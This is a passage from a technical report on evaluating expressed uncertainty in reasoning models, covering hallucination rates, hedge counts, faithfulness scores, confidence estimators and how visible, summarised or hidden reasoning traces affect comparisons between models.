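The rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer among the questions it failed to answer correctly. Because it excludes right answers, it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

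In the version of the test released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both at the "high" effort setting. The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how often a model was right, wrong or declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% and declined, or answered only in part, on about 10%, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it was right less often than Fable, on about 59% of the questions, but wrong on only about 5%, because it declined or partly answered far more of them, about 37%.

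The two models ran at different effort settings, as did others in the same rankings. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports results from the company's broader index for Carbon at high effort and for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. More reasoning could turn some refusals into right answers and others into wrong ones, so the settings may explain part of the gap.

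The date of a result also affects whether it can be compared with others. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The October version removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% shouldn't be compared with Carbon's 11%.

Models decline to answer in the reply itself, so a researcher can measure abstention whether the reasoning is visible, summarised or hidden, but she has to recognise it first. Sadi and colleagues found that their raters had marked many replies as incorrect, and a few as correct, when the model had only asked which team or person the user meant. The two raters agreed on these replies, so the usual agreement check missed the error. The researchers relabelled 247 of the 1,420 factual responses as abstentions. Replies can also be wrongly counted as abstentions. Four responses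 from one model reached the length limit without producing any text, and they counted as abstentions under the preregistered rules, though running out of space isn't an expression of doubt.

Decisiveness scores can also mislead when a model declines to answer. Gani and colleagues instructed their judge to give the maximum score to a reply that avoids the question, and one of their examples rates "not enough information" at 1.0. This is somewhat logical, since such a reply makes no claim to hedge. But a model that declined half the questions would then look more decisive than one that hedged every answer. Evaluators who use a similar prompt should exclude refusals from the average and report them separately.

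### Scoring faithful calibration

Hedges and refusals show how much doubt a model expresses, but not how much it should express given its intrinsic confidence. Gani and colleagues, in June 2026, adapted an earlier way of measuring this to long traces. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and give each step s the score

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

Here D is the step's decisiveness, as rated by a language model judge, and C is its estimated intrinsic confidence. Both range from 0 to 1. In the judge's examples, a statement that someone was "probably born" in a certain town has a decisiveness of 0.689. If C for that step is 0.70, F is 0.99, and if C is 0.30, F is 0.61.

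The formula does not show whether a step sounds too sure or not sure enough. A step that sounds 0.9 sure when C is 0.5 scores 0.6, and so does a step that sounds 0.5 sure when C is 0.9. The first would lead a user to trust it too much and the second too little, so anyone comparing models should report D and C as well as F.

Gani and colleagues estimate C in three ways:

- Hidden states: a method called RCC starts from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in a step. It uses the model's internal representations of the text to pick out the tokens most closely connected with the step before, averages their probabilities, and blends the result with a running score, at 40% for the new step and 60% for what came earlier. An early doubt therefore lowers the confidence of later steps.
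- Token probabilities: DeepConf looks at the five likeliest candidates for each token and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. If all five have a probability of 0.2, the average is 1.6. If one has 0.999 and the others 0.0001 each, it is 7.4, because the model has almost ruled the others out. Dividing by 8, and capping the result at 1, turns these into confidences of 0.20 and 0.92.
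- Repeated sampling: the model receives the question and the trace up to a given step, and writes ten new continuations. A small language model judges how many are consistent with the original step, and that share is C. To save money, the researchers test at most 20 steps per trace.

If a model is highly confident on most questions and always sounds sure, a plain average of F across traces will be high, even though the model sounds just as sure on the few questions where its confidence is low. Yona and colleagues therefore divided the confidence scale into equal bins and gave each bin the same weight. Reasoning models' confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves many of those bins empty.

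The replacement, cMFG*, sorts the traces by confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of traces. It then weights each bin's average faithfulness f by the bin's width w on the confidence scale:

cMFG* = Σ (w × f) / Σ w

Suppose half the traces have confidences from 0.6 to 0.9 and an average faithfulness of 0.70, and the other half have confidences from 0.9 to 1.0 and an average faithfulness of 0.90. The plain average is 0.80, but cMFG* is (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.90) / 0.4 = 0.75, because the less faithful half covers more of the confidence scale. Higher scores are better, even though the G stands for "gap". cMFG* covers only the range of confidence that a model shows, so scores for models with different ranges are not fully comparable.

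The larger problem is that the three estimates of C differ for the same traces. The table compares QwQ-32B with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, with results averaged over five question sets.

| Estimator of C | Confidence, QwQ-32B | Confidence, 8B model | cMFG*, QwQ-32B | cMFG*, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (RCC) | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| Token probabilities (DeepConf) | 0.694 | 0.766 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
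| Repeated sampling | 0.760 | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.660 |

QwQ-32B is more confident than the smaller model according to hidden states and sampling, but less confident according to token probabilities. The smaller model is more faithful by two of these estimates and less faithful by the third. On one very hard set of questions, QwQ-32B's decisiveness was 0.545, compared with a token-probability confidence of 0.607 and a hidden-state confidence of 0.820. It therefore expressed about the right amount of doubt by the first estimate and far too much by the second.

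The estimate that agrees most closely with decisiveness isn't necessarily the best one. Across whole traces, token probabilities tracked decisiveness most closely, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for sampling. Gani and colleagues explain that token probabilities follow the local wording of the trace, so some of that agreement may arise because both measures depend on the same words.

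The formula also assumes that D and C share a scale. For DeepConf, the scale is set by dividing raw scores by 8, a number the researchers chose from the values they saw in early experiments. A raw score of 5.6 becomes a confidence of 0.70. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.56 and changed every faithfulness score based on it. A ranking of models by faithfulness is therefore convincing only if it holds under more than one estimator.

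### Which estimators closed models permit

An evaluator comparing the three regimes doesn't have a free choice of estimators, because most of them require access that closed models don't give.

| Estimate of intrinsic confidence | What it requires | Open-weight model | Closed model with its trace withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | The model's weights | Yes | No |
| Probabilities of reasoning tokens | Weights, or a service that returns them | Yes | No |
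| Sampling from points in the trace | The raw trace and a way to continue it | Yes | No |
| Sampling whole answers | Repeated requests | Yes | Yes |

According to *SELFDOUBT*, commercial reasoning services don't expose the probabilities of reasoning tokens. Open weights don't help if the evaluator runs the model through a service that doesn't return these probabilities. Sadi and colleagues ran their five open-weight models through a cloud service, which returned empty probability fields on every call.

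Gani and colleagues classify their sampling method as needing only a model's output. This holds for models like DeepSeek-R1, whose output includes the trace. With a closed model, the evaluator has no trace to cut and continue, and can't use a summary instead.

She can still ask the whole question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree, as in the letter example. This is the only one of these estimates that works whether the reasoning is visible, summarised or hidden, so she can use it to compare all the models. It is expensive, because ten samples cost about ten times as much as one and each may involve thousands of hidden reasoning tokens. It also measures confidence only in the final answer, not in the steps before it, so she has to compare it with the decisiveness of that answer alone.

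## Comparing models on the same part of their output

An evaluator who compares models with visible, summarised and hidden reasoning can compare only their answers. When a model's reasoning is visible, she can also score the same output in full and with parts hidden, to measure how much the score depends on what she sees.

### The same-view design

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the same questions to every model in the same words, and ask for a short explanation with each answer so that there is room for a hedge. Save everything the models return.
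2. Strip out any trace or summary and give the judge the answers alone. The comparison between models rests on these scores.
3. For the models with visible traces, produce a summary of each saved trace.
4. Give the judge the trace, the summary and the answer from each of those runs as three separate texts, in random order and without the model's name.
5. For each run, subtract the answer's score from the trace's score, and then from the summary's.

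The differences in the last step come from one model and one set of runs, so they reflect the view, along with any tendency of the judge to misread one kind of text more than another. The evaluator should use the same runs for every view, because a new run would have a different trace and perhaps a different answer.

Suppose an open model hedges in 60% of its reasoning traces and 20% of its answers, while a closed model, which returns no reasoning, hedges in 25% of its answers. An evaluator who scores whatever each developer returns will compare 60% with 25% and conclude that the open model hedges more often, by 35 points. On answers alone, the closed model hedges more often, by 5 points. The 35-point gap is the 40-point difference between the open model's traces and its answers, minus the 5 points by which its answers trail the closed model's.

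The 5-point gap could still be due to chance. With 500 questions per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. Halving that margin would take about 2,000 questions per model.

A longer text is also more likely to contain a hedge. If every 100 words have a 20% chance of containing one, a 1,000-word trace has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Only 60% of the open model's traces contain a hedge, so they could be less hedged per word than its answers. Length affects comparisons between the models' answers too. If the closed model's answers run to 200 words and the open model's to 100, an equal density of hedges would mean that 36% of the closed model's answers contained one, well above the actual 25%. The evaluator should report hedges per thousand words as well, or set one word limit for all the models.

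Palod and colleagues made an earlier comparison of this kind in a user study, with people as judges. Each participant saw DeepSeek-R1's answers either alone, with a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, or with the full reasoning trace. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Participants correctly judged whether an answer was right 53.8% of the time from the answer alone, 56.2% with the summary and 60.4% with the full trace, though the groups were too small to establish that order.

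A model's reasoning trace can be less useful for predicting mistakes than its answer, even though the trace is longer. *Know What You Know* (2026) measured entropy in both parts of the same runs, using two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. Entropy in the answer predicted mistakes better than entropy in the trace, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.745 for the smaller model and 0.738 against 0.700 for the larger one.

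### Imitating the summarised regime

The 35% in the example depends on the summariser. The evaluator can't run a developer's summariser on another model's traces, but she can try several of her own and see how much the result changes.

Published prompts for summarising reasoning set different lengths. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) includes a prompt for a short summary, which cuts a reasoning trace to 280 characters, or about two sentences. The summariser prompt in *MEMENTO* (2026), a project on teaching models to condense their own context, sets a target of about 10% of the original length. It lists key results, assumptions and important rejected attempts as things to include, but doesn't mention expressions of doubt.

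At the other end is a summariser with instructions to keep every qualification. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested such an instruction on 1,200 clinical documents with three language models. Under a plain request for a summary, the models preserved the original level of certainty for 43–46% of the medical findings that they kept. When the prompt also told them to preserve hedged statements, the figure rose to 56–63%. (About a third of the phrases in the test ruled a condition out, as in "no evidence of", so these figures don't only concern hedges.)

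The instruction has to mention hedges or certainty specifically. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy in science summaries nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings, and 50.6% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. Even when the models were also told to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty, 40.1% of the paraphrases did so, although shifts towards more and less certainty were then about equally common.

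The evaluator could also include a summariser that copies selected sentences word for word. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared several ways of shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as "kind of" and "I wonder", were much rarer in the summaries than in the transcripts, but copying out the medical sentences left their rate almost unchanged. Reasoning traces are also fairly conversational, so whether a summariser rewrites or copies could matter as much as the length of the summary.

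It is harder to decide how random the summariser should be. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralisations at temperature 0, the least random setting, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty at that setting. The evaluator should probably try both temperature 0 and a higher temperature.

Suppose 48% of the open model's summaries contain a hedge with the summariser that keeps qualifications, 35% with a middling one and 22% with the brief one. A hedge also appears in 30% of the official summaries from a second closed model. Because 30% falls between 22% and 48%, the evaluator can't tell which model's summaries would be more hedged under the same summariser. If the official figure were 55%, she would have some reason to think the closed model's reasoning was more hedged. But the range only covers the summarisers she tried, and the developer's summariser might keep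 more hedges than any of them.

### Bounds for unseen traces

The first closed model returns no reasoning at all, so the evaluator knows only that 25% of its answers contain a hedge. Before going further, she should set aside any replies with no reasoning tokens. For the rest, the share of hedged answers a depends on the share of hedged traces t:

a = t × r + (1 − t) × q

Here r is the share of hedged traces that lead to a hedged answer, and q is the share of unhedged traces that do. Only a is known, so any limit on t needs an assumption about r or q.

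| Assumption | Share of traces with a hedge |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| An unhedged trace never leads to a hedged answer (q = 0) | At least 25% |
| At most 5% of unhedged traces do (q ≤ 0.05) | At least 21% |
| At least half of hedged traces lead to a hedged answer (r ≥ 0.5) | At most 50% |
| One in three does, as in the open model, and q = 0 | 75% |

Setting r to its maximum of 1 gives the lower bounds, t ≥ (a − q) / (1 − q). The upper bound is a / r, with r at its lowest plausible value.

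The lower bounds are better supported than the upper bound. In Young's study of misleading hints, models that mentioned a hint in the answer almost always mentioned it in the trace too, so q is small if the same is true of hedges. The upper bound requires a minimum for r, which is hard to set from Young's results because the share of hints that models carried over into the answer varied enormously. The last two rows of the table can't both be true, and we can't tell from the closed model's answers which is wrong.

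An official summary can raise the lower bound. If 40% of a closed model's summaries contain a hedge and the summariser never adds one, at least 40% of the traces must contain one. But summarisers occasionally add doubt. In Du and colleagues' test, about 2% of the findings came out more hedged than in the source. Belem and colleagues found that certainty fell in roughly 2–4% of claims when models reworked whole abstracts, and far more often when they rewrote single sentences that sounded very certain.

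If each claim left unhedged in the trace had a 2% chance of gaining a hedge in the summary, a summary of ten such claims would have about an 18% chance of gaining at least one. With q at 0.18, the lower bound falls from 40% to 27%. Both bounds are below the 60% of traces in which the open model hedges, so we can't tell from either one which model's reasoning contains more doubt.

### What each view conveys

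A hedge count shows what is in a text, but not how well someone could judge the model's confidence from it. Podolak and Verma (2025) came close to testing this in *Read Your Own Mind*. They gave 270 questions, from trivia to competition mathematics, to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and asked for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or adding "Wait" to make the model continue.

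Without a reasoning trace, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, the confidence scores kept improving with longer traces even though accuracy did not.

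Podolak and Verma suspected that the model had no ready sense of its own confidence and was summarising the alternatives it had written down. If so, another model should be able to do the same from the trace. They gave the traces to GPT-4o-mini, which worked as a separate reader:

1. The reader listed the candidate answers that came up in the trace.
2. The researchers labelled the candidates A, B, C and so on, and added an option for "unknown".
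3. The reader predicted, with a single letter, which answer the DeepSeek model would give.
4. The researchers took the probability that the reader assigned to each letter and calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p. Two candidates at 50% each give 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33, so a higher figure means more doubt.

With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's entropy identified mistakes about as well as the DeepSeek model's own stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851 respectively. But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on which questions were doubtful.

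Podolak and Verma's conclusion that the model has no directly accessible notion of its uncertainty seems too strong. A reader can recover a signal from the text even if the model also holds it internally, and Goodfire's probes often found DeepSeek-R1's final answer in its internal activity well before it appeared in the trace. The prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so these traces probably contained more explicit doubt than usual. The instructions for listing candidates asked for the correct answer to be included even if the trace never mentioned it, which may have introduced information from outside the trace.

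To adapt the test for comparing views, the evaluator should ask the reader how often the model would give the same answer if someone repeated the question, because predicting the answer is pointless when the reader can already see it. The reader makes this estimate from the question alone, then from the question with the answer, with the summary and with the trace. The evaluator can then compare the estimates with the actual agreement among repeated samples. The question-only condition is necessary because a reader can guess, without seeing any output, that a hard question will produce disagreement.

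In an invented example, the reader's estimates have a rank correlation with actual agreement of 0.30 from the question alone, 0.35 with the answer, 0.42 with the summary and 0.55 with the trace. The answer adds 0.05 over the question alone, and the trace adds 0.25. For a closed model, the evaluator can run only the question-only and answer conditions, plus the summary condition if there is an official summary, but those results are comparable with the open model's.

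A comparison based on agreement among samples needs more than a couple of samples per question. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used this agreement to predict which mathematics answers were correct in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. The average AUROC rose from 70.6 out of 100 with two samples to 79.4 with eight.

A score may also be low because the reader missed information in the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish the information available in a trace from the part that a given monitor extracts. The evaluator should therefore use more than one reader model and more than one wording of the request. People may also extract less information from long reasoning than a model does. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique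 Human Knowledge*, the experiment on AI advice, participants agreed with the AI about as often after brief reasoning as after extensive reasoning.

### Asking a closed model to reason in its answer

An evaluator who can't see a model's trace might ask the model to reason step by step in its answer, then score that text as if it were the trace. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, an ICML 2026 study, compared the two kinds of text in six reasoning models. The texts differed systematically in five ways: how much the model discussed how to construct its response, how much it talked to itself, how much it checked its work, how often it explored an approach and backtracked, and how clearly it signposted the structure. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the texts apart with over 90% accuracy.

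Much of the doubt in a trace appears during verifying and backtracking, so hedge counts probably differ too. The evaluator can't correct for the difference by measuring it on open models, because it depends on the model family. Classifiers trained to tell the texts apart in other models worked poorly on Claude models. The gap was also larger on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer, the cases where an evaluator would most expect doubt.

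If the hidden reasoning stays on, the reasoning in the answer may just be a tidy account of work the model has already done. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorted the steps in seven models' mathematical traces by type of thinking. Between 9% and 26% of the steps, depending on the model, involved checking or critiquing. The reasoning in the final responses was more compressed than in the traces.

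*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence for the shortcut. It found that reasoning written in the open was nearly as accurate as native reasoning and resembled it in wording and structure on two open models. However, GPT-6 Astra's native reasoning can't be switched off completely, and similar accuracy and structure don't guarantee a similar number of hedges.

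The evaluator can check this on open models by comparing hedges in their native traces with hedges in the reasoning they write on request. She can also ask every model, open or closed, to reason in its answer and compare the results. The judge then sees the same part of each model's output. But this measures how much doubt models express when asked to show their working, so the results belong in a separate column from the 20% and 25% for ordinary answers.

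## Separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of seeing it

Reasoning may change how much doubt a model expresses in its answer, even if nobody reads the reasoning. Showing the reasoning to a judge also gives the judge more text to score. If an evaluator compares a model that displays its reasoning with one that answers directly, both factors differ, so the evaluator can't tell which one caused a difference in expressed uncertainty.

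### The two-by-two design

The evaluator separates the two effects by asking one model the same questions with reasoning on and off. The judge then scores every reply twice, once with the trace and once without. The table reuses the example of the invented open model that hedged in 60% of its traces and 20% of its answers, and adds a made-up figure of 28% for answers given without reasoning.

| Replies containing a hedge | Trace withheld | Trace shown |
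|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 20% | 60% |
| Reasoning off | 28% | 28% (there is no trace) |

Reasoning lowers the share of hedged replies by 8 points when the trace is withheld. Showing the trace raises that share by 40 points when reasoning is on. An evaluator who compared visible reasoning with direct answers would find a 32-point increase and might conclude that reasoning makes the model more doubtful, when it made the answers less hedged.

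The bottom row holds only one result. To get a second, the evaluator could switch the reasoning mode off and ask for a few lines of working before the answer, and the judge could read or skip those lines. The rows would then compare long reasoning with short reasoning, so they would no longer test whether reasoning matters at all.

The rows with and without reasoning should come from the same model weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow this because they skip the reasoning trace when the response starts with an empty thinking block. GPT-6 Astra does not allow it.

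Switching reasoning on doesn't guarantee a trace either. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked several models whether particular objects appeared in photographs. One model, InternVL3-8B, wrote a trace for only half of the 1,000 questions. Its "yes" answers were wrong 13.1% of the time without a trace and 6.0% with one, but the two groups contain different questions, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The evaluator should keep every reply in the row for its assigned setting and report how many had no trace.

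Stated probabilities simplify the design because they stay the same whether or not the judge sees the trace, so they can differ only between reasoning conditions. Most research on reasoning and confidence uses these probabilities, so it measures the effect of reasoning but not the effect of seeing it.

### What happens when a model reasons

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six question sets, two testing factual recall and four containing harder multiple-choice questions. The counterparts also had to work step by step, so the study compared long, exploratory reasoning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

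The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 settings. In the other three, their counterparts had a higher AUROC. The researchers attributed this to the multiple-choice artefact described earlier.

These are probably not 36 separate results, because in the May 2025 preprint two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical accuracy and calibration scores on all six sets, to three decimal places. Two different models would hardly ever match so closely, so one set of figures is presumably a copy of the other. Counting the duplicated figures once leaves 27 wins in 30 settings. The preprint's full results include another exception, on the mathematics part of a test called MMLU-Pro, where one reasoning model had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart (0.105 against 0.094). The abstract that Yoon and colleagues published at NeurIPS keeps the original count of 33 in 36,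 but on either count the reasoning models win most of the time.

The duplication matters most for Qwen3, because it is the only model in the study that could switch its reasoning on and off. A follow-up experiment reports Qwen3's results separately. In it, the models chose a phrase such as "highly likely" without seeing the probability attached to it. On NonambigQA, one of the recall sets, reasoning cut Qwen3's ECE from 0.370 to 0.246. Its accuracy barely changed (51.0% to 51.6%), so nearly all of the improvement came from the confidence it stated.

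To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the researchers edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either the hedges or the "non-linear" parts, where the model explored alternatives and backtracked. They then gave each edited trace back to the model and asked for its answer and confidence. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

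| Trace before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning hurt calibration the most, although accuracy held steady. This supports the idea that exploring other answers helps a model state a sensible confidence. But the edit kept only the material that supported the final answer, and reading this one-sided argument may have caused part of the model's extra confidence.

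Without hedges like "maybe" in its trace, the model became overconfident and stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. So hedges in a closed model's trace can affect the confidence it reports to users, even if the developer never shows them the trace.

Yoon and colleagues also induced slow thinking in the non-reasoning models by putting three of R1-Distill's traces in the prompt as examples. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The 0.150 baseline makes the gain look larger than it was, because it comes from a two-step prompt that worked poorly for GLM-4. With the study's usual prompt, GLM-4's ECE was 0.084. The other two models also improved, but by less.

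The NeurIPS abstract's claim that this experiment fully isolates slow thinking as the source of the gains seems too strong. The examples also had a hesitant tone, which the models could have copied into their confidence ratings. Three examples of ordinary, direct reasoning would have been a useful control, but the researchers don't report one.

When the researchers stopped the reasoning models at successive points in their traces, calibration improved steadily from start to finish. Adding "Wait" at the end to make the models continue did not reliably improve calibration further.

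### Overconfidence at higher effort

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to answer five sets of questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models were usually overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% when they were wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, none reached 40% accuracy.

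The researchers then varied the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini. They report in their abstract that the models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the detailed results are mixed. Averaged over all five sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more.

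The clearest evidence for growing overconfidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. On these, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini became more confident in its wrong answers. But these questions don't show whether its confidence in correct answers rose by more than 7 points, in which case its stated confidence would also have become better for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

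Mei and colleagues also tested what they call introspection. In a new session, a model received the reasoning and answer from the first session and stated its confidence in that answer. One model answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year is 1969. After reviewing the reasoning for flaws, the model lowered its confidence to 20%.

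Introspection improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, particularly on SimpleQA and when the prompt asked for flaws. Claude's calibration got worse, with the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubling. It isn't clear that the first two models were finding their own mistakes. If a model is overconfident, a prompt that makes it more critical of everything will also lower its ECE, as would subtracting 20 points from every rating. An improvement in AUROC would be better evidence, because subtracting a constant from every rating doesn't change AUROC.

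Differences in access to the models' reasoning may have affected this experiment too. For models that didn't give access to their internal reasoning, the researchers asked for a reasoning trace in the response. In the second session, the model may therefore have been reviewing an explanation written for a reader, which differs systematically from a native trace. The difference between Claude and the other two models may be partly due to the kind of text each one reviewed.

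### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Yoon and colleagues compared the calibration of reasoning models with that of their non-reasoning counterparts, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated at all. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on NonambigQA was 0.195, much better than its counterpart's 0.297 but still poor. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 55%.

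The studies also compared different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues compared ordinary reasoning with long reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared low effort with high effort in models that were already reasoning. Podolak and Verma found a large gain in AUROC from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning. Calibration may improve a lot when a model starts to reason and then level off, or even get worse on questions where the model lacks the relevant fact and more reasoning only makes it more confident in a wrong answer.

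Task difficulty explains some of the gap, since ECE rose with effort most visibly on SimpleQA. It can't explain all of it, because NonambigQA also tests recall and the reasoning models did better there.

The researchers asked for confidence in different ways, which has been overlooked. Mei and colleagues asked for a number. Yoon and colleagues normally offered ten labelled bands, but also tried phrases alone and numbers alone. The table gives the ECE on NonambigQA for the last two variants, with the non-reasoning model or mode first in each pair.

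| Pair | Phrase: without → with long reasoning | Number: without → with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.380 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.217 → 0.306 |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.357 → 0.330 |
| Qwen3, off and on | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.379 → 0.380 |

Long reasoning improved ECE in three of the four pairs when models expressed their confidence in phrases, but in only one when they used numbers. If Yoon and colleagues had asked only for numbers and reported only ECE, their results on this set would have looked much more like those of Mei and colleagues.

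However, AUROC was higher with long reasoning in all four pairs, even when the models gave their confidence as numbers. It rose from 0.672 to 0.770 for the first pair and from 0.659 to 0.725 for Qwen3. The reasoning models' numbers were too high overall, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better. Mei and colleagues used two calibration measures and no ranking measure, so they couldn't have detected this kind of improvement.

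On balance, the evidence suggests that long reasoning makes stated confidence more informative but doesn't reliably bring it down to the right level. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ now. An evaluator comparing reasoning with no reasoning should ask for confidence in the same format in both conditions and report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

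### Token probabilities after reasoning

To score faithfulness in both rows of the design, the evaluator needs an estimate of intrinsic confidence that works equally well with and without reasoning. The answer's token probabilities often do not meet this requirement.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It scored each method of estimating confidence by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

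| | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Separate "Thinking" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (single answer) | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate, but it also made the token probabilities almost useless for identifying correct answers. Welch and colleagues attribute this to "implicit answer conditioning". By the time the model writes its answer, the trace usually already points to one, so the answer is easy to predict from the text before it. A high probability then shows that the answer fits the trace, which may be wrong.

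To test whether mentions of the final answer in the trace inflate the model's confidence in it, the researchers masked every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. On a set of open-ended questions, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the inflation.

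There are exceptions, such as a test of recognising cat and dog breeds, where agreement among samples also became a worse guide when the model reasoned, its score falling from 0.525 to 0.264. The damage to token probabilities also varies between models. In Singal's test with photographs, the entropy of the answer's tokens identified false "yes" answers very well in the version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly (AUROC 0.899), but no better than chance in the Thinking version (0.492). In a reasoning model from the GLM family, it scored 0.716. Singal concludes that the collapse depends on the training recipe, which is plausible, but the figures rest on only 34 to 51 false "yes" answers per model. There was also no GLM version without reasoning for comparison, so reasoning may have lowered GLM's score too.

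Text-only models have a similar problem. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) stopped five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models after each tenth of their traces and recorded the probability of every answer option. Accuracy improved as the models read more of their own reasoning, but confidence rose at similar rates on right and wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, the confidence gap between them shrank for most of the models.

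Measuring confidence in a way that reasoning inflates can reverse a comparison of two models' faithfulness. Suppose two reasoning models each give their usual answer in 6 of 10 samples, so their confidence measured by agreement is 0.6, while the probability of the answer's tokens is 0.98 for both. The first model hedges and has a decisiveness of 0.6, while the second sounds completely certain and has a decisiveness of 1.0. The first model is more faithful when confidence is measured by agreement, but the second appears more faithful when it is measured by token probability.

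| Faithfulness, 1 − \|D − C\| | Model that hedges | Model that sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| C from agreement (0.6) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C from answer tokens (0.98) | 0.62 | 0.98 |

If the evaluator judges faithfulness by token probabilities, a model that leaves its uncertainty unstated will look more faithful than one that states it. She should therefore use agreement among samples, which she can also measure in closed models. Each sample needs a new reasoning trace, because if she generates one trace and samples only the answer, that trace will already have determined most of the answers.

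Agreement also isn't equally reliable with and without reasoning. On MathVista, it ranked answers much better with reasoning, so a model might seem more faithful when it reasons only because the estimate of its confidence has improved. With an open model, a researcher can also check the direct answers against token probabilities, which work reasonably well when there is no reasoning trace.

### Matching reasoning effort

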